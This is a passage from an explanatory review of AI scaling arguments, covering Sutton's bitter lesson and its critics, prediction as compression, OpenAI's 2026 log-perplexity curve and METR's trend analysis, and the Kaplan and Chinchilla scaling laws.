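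James Baker, one of Dragon's inventors, also co-founded a company that planned around cheaper computation. At each stage, it aimed to build the best recogniser that current desktop computers could run in real time, rather than the one with the lowest possible error rate. After fifteen years of this, the company produced Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a very successful dictation program.

In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, or described objects as assemblies of tube-like solids called generalised cylinders. SIFT, a later method, used hand-designed rules to describe distinctive patches of an image. Convolutional networks instead learn their own pattern detectors, called filters, from examples. Sutton grants that they keep some human ideas, notably convolution, which means applying the same filter across the whole image so that the network doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat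 separately in each part of it.

### History, advice and forecast

Sutton's generalisation gets the direction of history right in all four fields, but it understates how much human design remained. He also advises researchers to stop building in their own ideas about the world and build only "meta-methods" that can discover such things. This is sensible for someone who can wait decades for results, but someone who needs them in five years could reasonably do otherwise, since Sutton himself says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term.

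The forecast that scaling up existing systems will lead to AGI came from people other than Sutton. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, traces the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to a misreading of Sutton's essay, or possibly to overstatement by Sutton himself. Even if the winning methods are general and use a lot of computation, many other methods with those traits will still lose.

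By 2022, Gwern Branwen had concluded that automated architecture search was a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. The method uses computation to try out network designs so that people don't have to, which seems to fit Sutton's recommendation, and Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* having been very interested in it. Branwen also thought the lesson was "bitter for both sides", because some researchers had the right idea years earlier but lacked the computation and data to make it work.

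### Whether the cases are typical

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Sutton's examples of games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended, while common sense is open-ended. The objection was reasonable in February 2020, but GPT-3 appeared three months later, and language has since become the best evidence for Sutton's generalisation, partly because Sutton did not choose it with hindsight. He told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that neural networks' success at language had surprised him too.

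Nielsen looks outside AI for counterexamples to the bitter lesson. People write operating systems by hand, and mathematical insight has done far more than faster chips to speed up the factoring of large numbers. He anticipates the reply that these aren't AI, and answers that this reply defines AI as whatever hand-written methods are bad at. He also thought deep learning would not routinely produce operating systems for decades, if ever. The operating system example has become much less convincing. Operating systems are still made of ordinary code, but Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that models were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic.

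Physics provides a stronger counterexample. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says traditional deep learning is almost hopeless at some problems in particle physics unless researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This limit does little to weaken the scaling view of AGI, because much of an AGI's work, such as judging an essay or running a meeting, would be hard to express mathematically.

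The word "general" in Sutton's lesson describes the method, and a general method can produce a narrow system. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but points out that a system for predicting protein shapes still benefits from concentrating on proteins, even if its builders need to know less and less about them. Patel gave Sutton the example of MuZero, a DeepMind method that could learn many games but needed separate training for each. Sutton answered that DeepMind hadn't been trying to build one agent for all of them. GPT-3 is better evidence that a general method can produce a general system, since one network attempted dozens of tasks.

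### The human design that remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that researchers had moved their effort elsewhere and stopped counting it. They still design the convolutions, choose the architecture and training regime, and label the data. Brooks described a network that mistook a taped stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But working out an object's real colour from a photograph is complicated, and the network had not learned to do it. Brooks thought that teaching it with a vast set of labelled images would be just as much a way of building in knowledge.

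In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus made a similar complaint about DeepMind's game programs, which still had convolution and tree search built in. Sutton regards search as one of the two great general methods, so only the convolution counts against his argument.

In *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020), Beren Millidge argues that most progress in AI has come from inventing new structures that can use more computation. No amount of computing power would let a plain network of the 1990s classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Older recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time, do far worse on language than Transformers, even with much more compute and data.

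A defender can reply that the Transformer is a general method, unlike a hand-written rule about rooks. It has no built-in knowledge of grammar or geography, and it works on images and computer code as well as prose. This is a good defence of Sutton, who never suggested that general methods would arise without human invention. It is less useful to a forecaster, because the Transformer still had to be invented, and trends in chip prices could not have shown when that would happen.

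Architecture has still mattered since then. In 2022 Branwen thought that large enough versions of much simpler networks might do just as well as the Transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the others. Branwen later acknowledged in a note that the simpler networks have remained "distinctly inferior" and that developers don't use them. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (November 2026) still describes choosing an architecture for a particular dataset as largely trial and error.

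### Sutton's objection to language models

Brooks's point about labels became much weaker once models could learn from raw text. *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021) argues, as a corollary of the bitter lesson, that if large models and datasets work best, anything that limits their size, such as labelling by hand, becomes the bottleneck. But people wrote the text too, which is what bothers Sutton.

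He told Patel in September 2025 that language models clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, perhaps when human data runs out. Language models would then be another example of the bitter lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken by a more general one.

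Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, it has no goal in the world, so nothing it says is right or wrong, and nothing in its normal use corrects it. He wants an agent that takes in a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. The agent would learn to predict the consequences of its actions and to estimate how well it is doing. In chess, for example, capturing a piece raises the estimated chance of winning, which reinforces the move long before the game is over. Sutton says animals learn in much this way, without anyone showing them the correct answers.

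Patel replied that language models could be the starting point for this kind of learning. He argued that a pretrained model gets some answers right, which gives RL something to reward, and that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad does seem to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from experience. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into that approach and lose to those with more scalable methods.

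Sutton goes too far in saying that language models have no goal or ground truth. That describes pretraining much better than it describes a model later trained on problems with checkable answers. His best precedent is Go, where AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had started from them. But AlphaGo reached superhuman strength first, about a year and a half earlier. If AGI followed the same pattern, language models could reach it first and be surpassed later. Learning from experience is also much easier in Go, as in Dota, than in most jobs.

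Critics of language models were delighted with the interview, and Marcus announced that "even Sutton, the patron saint of scaling" had come round to their view. The two men object for nearly opposite reasons, as Marcus wants AI to have more built-in human knowledge and Sutton thinks language models rely on too much of it. In slides for a machine-learning conference, Anna Rogers (2026) used Sutton's remarks to ask why developers adjust their mix of training data to suit benchmarks if more compute is the solution.

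### Amodei's reply

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei called the bitter lesson and his own seven-factor "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis "basically the same". When Patel raised Sutton's objection, Amodei answered that RL was developing as pretraining had. Developers had started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and were now adding many other tasks. He expected models to generalise more widely as a result.

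Patel asked why companies were building practice environments to teach models to use office software if models can learn on the fly. Amodei said the aim was to give a model enough variety to generalise, without covering every skill. He agreed it is puzzling that models need so much more text than people do, but guessed that this "probably doesn't matter".

He is right that both hypotheses play down clever new methods. They differ more over data. Amodei's list includes the quantity and breadth of data, which for language models has mostly meant human writing. Sutton counts training on that writing as building in human knowledge. But an agent that learned entirely from its own varied experience would also fit Amodei's list. Amodei and Sutton can therefore agree about general methods and computation but disagree about language models.

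### What the lesson implies about AGI

Nielsen complained that the word "ultimately" in Sutton's essay could mean 5 years, 20 or 100. Sutton does not claim to know which, and he told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70. Defenders of short timelines can answer that they take only the direction of progress from Sutton and get their dates from trends in compute and performance. That is reasonable, but the case for those dates then rests on the trends alone.

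The lesson weakens the common argument that AGI must be far away because nobody knows how to program common sense or good judgement. Nobody knew how to program good judgement in Go either, but programs learned to play it better than the best humans. The lesson is also a reason to doubt that a lab will reach AGI by writing down what its researchers know about thinking. But it does not imply that language models are the general method that will succeed, or that anyone has invented that method yet. Someone who accepted the lesson when Deep Blue won in 1997 could have predicted that search and learning would one day beat the best Go players, but could not have known that it would take 19 years.

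## Intelligence as prediction and compression

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton recommended learning at scale but didn't name a task for the system to learn. Believers in scaling have mostly chosen text prediction. The usual argument that such a simple task can produce intelligence starts from a result in information theory, that predicting text well and compressing it well are the same problem. Compression here is lossless, meaning a computer can restore the original file exactly.

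### Why a predictor is a compressor

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed in 1948 that the length of the shortest code for a message depends on how probable the message is. An ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits to record an event with probability *p*. This quantity, called the event's surprisal, is also a language model's loss on one prediction.

Arithmetic coding, which engineers developed in the 1970s, puts this ideal into practice. The sender and receiver have the same model. Suppose the message is three words long and the model gives the words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each given the words before it.

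1. The sender divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among all possible opening words, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The actual word gets half of the range, say 0 to 0.5.
2. The sender divides that range among all possible next words. The actual word gets a quarter of it, say 0.25 to 0.375.
3. The last word gets an eighth of what remains, say 0.25 to 0.265625.

The final range is 1/64 wide. The six binary digits 010000 identify it, because every binary fraction that starts with them falls inside it. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the words. The message takes 6 bits, the sum of the three surprisals (1 + 2 + 3). With a worse model that gave each word a probability of 1/16, it would have taken 12. When the probabilities are not powers of 1/2, the method uses at most about two bits more than the sum of the surprisals, however long the message is.

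The length of the file therefore depends on the model's average surprisal. This average is the cross-entropy, or pretraining loss. If *P* is the true distribution of the text and *Q* is the model's, then

H(*P*, *Q*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *Q*(*x*) = H(*P*) + D(*P*‖*Q*)

The entropy, H(*P*), is the unpredictability that no model can remove. D(*P*‖*Q*) is the extra loss caused by the model's errors, and it is never negative. For example, a coin that lands heads three times out of four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits per toss. A model that gives heads and tails equal probability has an average loss of 1 bit per toss, about 0.19 bits more than the entropy. Nobody knows the entropy of English, so it is hard to say how much a model with a loss of 1 bit could still improve.

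Compressors also imply predictions. If a program needs 10 bits to store a text with one ending and 12 bits to store it with another, it in effect assigns the first ending four times the probability of the second.

None of this is controversial. The controversial step is from "good compressor" to "intelligent", which Shannon's mathematics does not cover.

### Solomonoff, Hutter and Legg

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and averages their predictions using those weights. A program 10 bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Since a short program that reproduces a long stretch of data is a compressed version of it, the predictor gives the most weight to the programs that compress the data best.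 Solomonoff later proved that if some computable process generates the data, the predictor's total expected squared error stays finite over endless predictions, with a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program for that process. No computer can run this predictor, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce the right output.

Marcus Hutter combined the predictor with a planner in 2000. The resulting ideal agent, AIXI, works out what each possible course of action would lead to and takes the one with the highest expected reward. In 2007 Hutter and his former student Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, proposed a formal measure of intelligence:

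Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ with computable rules. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments get more weight.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure scores an agent by how much reward it gets across many environments, giving more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. Hutter's AIXI agent combines prediction with planning. People who cite Hutter for the slogan "compression is intelligence" tend to leave out the planning.

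Since 2006 Hutter has offered a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, and in 2020 he raised the fund to €500,000 and the sample to a gigabyte. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so entrants can't save space by storing the text in the program, which has to run on one processor core in about 50 hours. In September 2024 the record was 110.8 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per character. The winning program blends the predictions of many statistical models, but it can't answer a question or write a letter. The rules exclude large language models, whose parameters alone take up more space than the text, so the results are little help in judging whether those models are intelligent.

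### The last fractions of a bit

Branwen's argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* concerns real networks late in training, when they have learned the common words and phrases and what is left to learn is rare and subtle. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which a woman called Janelle eats ice cream because "he", or "she", likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but a model that always picks the right one scores less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guesses at random. Guessing adds only 1 bit, spread over a sentence of about 70 characters.

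Knowing that a freezer doesn't melt ice cream, or following a dozen scheming guests through a dinner party in a novel, also lowers a model's average loss only slightly. Branwen argues that only real understanding can produce all of these small gains. On this view, the last reductions in loss require the deepest understanding, so a small fall in a loss that is already low can matter more than a large fall early in training.

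Branwen uses compression to explain why a network couldn't succeed by memorising alone. A network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, and memorised answers are easier to learn, so they come first. But the internet contains too many sums to store. As training continues, the table of answers becomes too big and the general method predicts better for its size. GPT-3's results fit this account. It got 80% of three-digit additions right, and when Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 such problems, they found 17 of them.

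Before GPT-3, Branwen doubted that prediction would produce intelligence in practice, beyond the complaint that it felt like a magic trick. AIXI also solves AI in theory, but it would need a computer larger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, because examples of good reasoning are buried in so much noise. Networks might have to be absurdly large, the architecture might be incapable of abstraction, or training might keep adding facts without ever producing thought. GPT-3 made these worries look much less serious, but one of them could still apply at larger scales.

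The human benchmark of about 0.7 bits is less well supported than the rest of the argument. In 1951 Shannon had people guess successive letters of a text, and could only place the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter and got about 1.3. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models such as GPT-3 Ada, which was plainly less intelligent than a person.

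A defender can answer, probably correctly, that Ada's advantage on trivia, such as names and stock phrases, outweighed its failures of reasoning. But then an average loss at the human level doesn't show understanding at the human level. Branwen's conclusion requires a model to match people on *every* string of text, which is much harder than matching their average loss, and nobody knows how low a model's average loss would have to be to ensure that.

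### Tests of compression against ability

In "Language Modeling Is Compression" (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind connected language models to an arithmetic coder and used them to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, shrank the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It shrank the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, which is designed for audio. This is good evidence that learning to predict text produces some general skill at finding patterns.

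The researchers pointed out that these results leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it along with the file would mean sending 140 times the original data. They also trained Transformers with at most 3.2 million parameters on Wikipedia. These compressed Wikipedia well even with their own size included, but made the images and speech larger. Jack Rae, then at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that counting parameters is the wrong test, because a sender could transmit the short training program and let the receiver train the model while decoding. The length of the encoded data is then the sum of the losses during training. This answers the objection about model size in theory, but it would be an impractical way to send a file.

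These figures also make the familiar objection that gzip compresses files but isn't intelligent look weaker. Gzip, which replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies, shrank the Wikipedia text to about 32% of its size, or 2.6 bits per character. On Branwen's scale, sentences don't yet make sense at that level. Chinchilla shrank the text to 8.3%, or about 0.66 bits per character. Someone who thinks better compression reflects greater intelligence should therefore expect gzip to be unintelligent, because it compresses text poorly.

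The Hutter Prize record is a better counterexample, as its 0.89 bits per character seems close to human performance. The score is that low partly because the Wikipedia file is full of markup and formulaic entries, which are easier to predict than ordinary prose. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia. Bits per character are comparable only between systems tested on the same text, and even then a specialised program can score well without being able to do anything else.

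Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested the link between compression and ability more directly in "Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly" (2024). They measured how well about 30 public language models compressed web pages, computer code and mathematics papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. Models that needed fewer bits to encode the text had higher average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each area the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits used and scores, and it held across models of different sizes from different developers.

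*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found that the relationship is logarithmic, at least for code. The study covered more programming languages and tasks than earlier work, gave each model a little extra training so that unfamiliar question formats would not lower its scores, and measured compression on unseen code from GitHub. The straight line found in earlier work was probably a short piece of this curve. On a plain logarithmic curve, equal *percentage* cuts in the loss bring equal gains, so a cut of 0.01 bits is worth more when the loss is already low. This is roughly what one would expect from Branwen's argument.

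Both studies are correlational. Larger models trained on better data tend to do well at everything, and a developer could lower the loss on code by training on more code without making the model better at other things. Both studies also tested base models, which have had only pretraining or something close to it. The most important changes in AI since 2024 have come in the stages after pretraining.

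### OpenAI's loss curve

For several years the leading labs kept their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that AI's many techniques are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to use log-perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, and each would commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

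Log-perplexity is another name for the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's chart uses natural logarithms, which give values about 0.69 times those in bits. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Code is more predictable than prose, so none of the chart's values can be compared directly with Branwen's.

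The values below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a short summary of the announcement. The last column converts each value into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
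| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

A 40% model and a 47% one are remarkably different. Branwen's argument explains why, since easy tokens dominate the average and most of the improvement may be in the few hard ones.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted a trend to OpenAI's 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) places a break in the trend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss would take between five and six months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69.

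The factor of seven is uncertain, because the faster trend covers only about nine months and a handful of models. METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so a new tokenizer can shift the loss even if the model's ability hasn't changed, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, partly because newer models train on more code,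 though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Loss improved only slowly before the break in 2026. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. For OpenAI's main models, the graph looks very much like a plateau, although Raschka takes it to show that pretraining never hit one. The exception is GPT-4.5, which was larger and scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. This suggests that a bigger network could still lower the loss, and that OpenAI was for some reason not building on it.

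The LessWrong user gw (2026) bases a deflationary reading on this in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, in much the same terms. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow again when OpenAI has caught up. Pachocki thinks another rush of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

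Anthropic's curve, which its chief science officer Jared Kaplan published on 4 December, offers a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had never flattened as OpenAI's had. The two companies used different test data, so the curves can't be used to compare how well their models predict. But the contrast favours gw's explanation for a good part of OpenAI's sevenfold change, and is also consistent with a smaller acceleration across the industry.

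### Gains that the loss does not register

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to relying on it alone. Large-scale RL greatly raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but hardly changed the loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are ECI scores, as they appear to be, the gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

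Loss therefore did not reflect the most important development of 2024 and 2025, the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that these models brought a sudden jump on three of four measures and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat over the same period. The three measures give heavy weight to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

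The opposite mismatch also occurred. When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that using it better can raise benchmark scores even when the loss has barely moved. If OpenAI's gains came first from better use of output and later from lower loss, overall capability could have grown steadily. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis, and it is hard to test without more data from the labs.

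Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much the loss leaves out. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and computed the loss of each one's base model. Together, this loss and the release date predicted the ECI score well (R² = 0.90). Among models with the same loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly gain of the best open models. The estimate of that share is uncertain, ranging from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to the leading closed models. The result was nearly the same whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture, which weakens Ord's worry about code, though only for open models.

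So about half of recent progress in this sample came with better prediction, and the other half came from RL and other work after pretraining. This makes the loss a fairly good indicator for forecasters, but it causes problems when used as a safety limit. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more RL, which has alignment problems of its own. A lab could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Ivanov notes that a model which never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that happens, no matter how capable it is in every other way.

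### Prediction and action

The o3 example is also relevant to the objection, similar to Sutton's, that predicting is not acting. During pretraining, a language model predicts each word from the text a person actually wrote, so its mistakes don't accumulate. An agent has to continue from its own mistakes. If each step had a 99% chance of success and any failure were fatal, an agent would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Relatedly, AIXI needed a planner because knowing what would follow from each action doesn't determine which action to take.

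The usual reply is that text records what people do as well as what they say, so a model that can predict what a good programmer would type next can write programs by outputting its predictions. This works, but it gives the model no obvious way to become better than the people it learned from, and it does little to teach the model to recover from errors they would not have made. RL can do both where a grader can detect success. Raschka seems about right that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training teaches it to use that knowledge. The claim that prediction amounts to intelligence is then too strong, but the argument for short timelines requires only that better predictors make better agents after RL, and Ivanov's data suggest that they do.

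Reliability is harder to judge from a loss curve because, as with Branwen's pronoun, a rare but important token barely affects the average. Suppose that one token in every 10,000 is critical, and the model gives the right choice a probability of 1% when it should give 99%. This raises its log-perplexity by less than 0.0005. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 0.08, more than 150 times as much. A model could therefore make a disastrous error on every critical token and still have an excellent loss, and a better loss doesn't show that it has stopped making those errors. Loss also doesn't show which abilities a model has gained. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

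## What scaling laws say and what they leave out

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, amount of training data or training compute. Developers can train many small models cheaply, fit a formula to their losses, and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it.

### The 2020 formulas

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Their main results were three power laws:

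L(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

L(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^0.095

L(*C*) = (*C*c / *C*)^0.050

*L* is the loss in nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and each token's position. *D* is the number of training tokens, and *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. The constants are *N*c = 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, *D*c = 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and *C*c = 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. They set the height of each curve, but their values depend on the tokenizer and so have no deeper meaning. Each formula applies only when no other factor limits the model, and the third assumes the developer chooses the best model size for the compute budget.

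Taking logarithms turns the first formula into a straight line, log L = 0.076 log *N*c − 0.076 log *N*, so researchers plot the losses on logarithmic axes and fit a line to them. The line's slope gives the exponent and its height gives the constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a cut of about 5%.

Some of these lines stayed straight over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly mattered, since changing its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. GPT-3 then extended the compute trend by another two orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues saw only a slight departure from it, if any. But Kaplan and colleagues admitted they had no solid theory of why it all worked, which made it hard to know when to trust the formulas.

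The formulas also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this looks odd at first, because the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. But larger models learn more from each token, so training a huge model and stopping early seemed to be the way to reach a given loss with the least compute.

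### How Chinchilla changed the balance

Two years later a DeepMind team found that this advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from its finite training data. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute in FLOP is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

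The team estimated the best balance in three ways. First, they trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, tried many model sizes within each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the formula above and calculated the minimum. All three methods implied that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about three times as much of each.

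Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result partly to how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate gradually over a run, and a model performs best if it reaches its minimum as the data runs out. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. Many of their models were also very small, and the best-fit line bends slightly as models grow.

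"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested the new advice with Chinchilla, which was trained with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from finite size, by the formula | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from finite data, by the formula | 0.25 | 0.16 |
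| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher and GPT-3 were both trained on too little data for their size. By the team's estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should have had about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as it got. This helps explain why, in DeepMind's own *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Gopher fell noticeably off the trend line that fitted smaller models in the same family. That paper suggested that either Gopher was under-trained or the trend itself was bending.

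Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though it minimises only training compute. Developers now often train smaller models on far more data than the ratio suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

The direction of Chinchilla's correction is well supported, but its exact exponents are not. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work from partly reconstructed data, disputes the reported confidence intervals, which do look too narrow. Chinchilla's third method put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, while the other two methods gave 0.49 and 0.50. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sensibly treats a scaling law as a local description of particular experiments, since different experiments can have different slopes.

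The 2020 scaling results fell on very straight lines, but the field still spent two years building models with too many parameters for the amount of data they were trained on. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating these curves.

### GPT-3's curve

For the GPT-3 family, the fitted relationship between loss and compute was

loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

with *C* in petaflop/s-days. The table extends it to a thousand times GPT-3's compute. The costs start from Branwen's rough estimate of $5 million and assume that the price of an operation never falls.

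| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token | Cost at GPT-3's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 18% | $5 million |
| 36,400 | 1.55 | 21% | $50 million |
| 364,000 | 1.39 | 25% | $500 million |
| 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 29% | $5 billion |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.048, or about 0.895, a cut of roughly 10%. Halving the loss would take nearly 1.9 million times as much compute (2^(1/0.048)).

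In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits and the second is in nats. Branwen started from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and took log₂ 10 = 3.32. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, and Kaplan's formula gives the same value for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Measured in nats, the loss therefore fell from 2.30 to 1.73, about a quarter.

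Even that comparison uses different test texts for the two models. On Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet, Brown and colleagues report that perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3, which is a 16% fall in loss, from 3.58 to 3.02 nats.

The correction helps Branwen's larger argument. Branwen asked what another cut in loss of about 30% might bring if a 50% cut had produced GPT-3's new abilities. If a cut of 25% or less was enough to produce them, then going from 1.73 to 1.24 would be at least as large a proportional step.

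Branwen also thought a model with a loss of 1.24 would still predict text less well than people do, which looks doubtful. Kaplan's web text averaged 4.3 characters per token. At that rate, GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, already below the 0.7 that Branwen gives for people. The conversion is rough because the texts differ, but it adds to the doubts about that human figure.

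### Steady progress or diminishing returns

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same percentage. If compute grows exponentially over time, the loss falls by a constant percentage each year, and a chart of progress looks steady. But each tenfold step costs ten times as much as the one before. In the table, the first extra $45 million reduces the loss by 0.18 nats, and the last $4.5 billion reduces it by 0.15.

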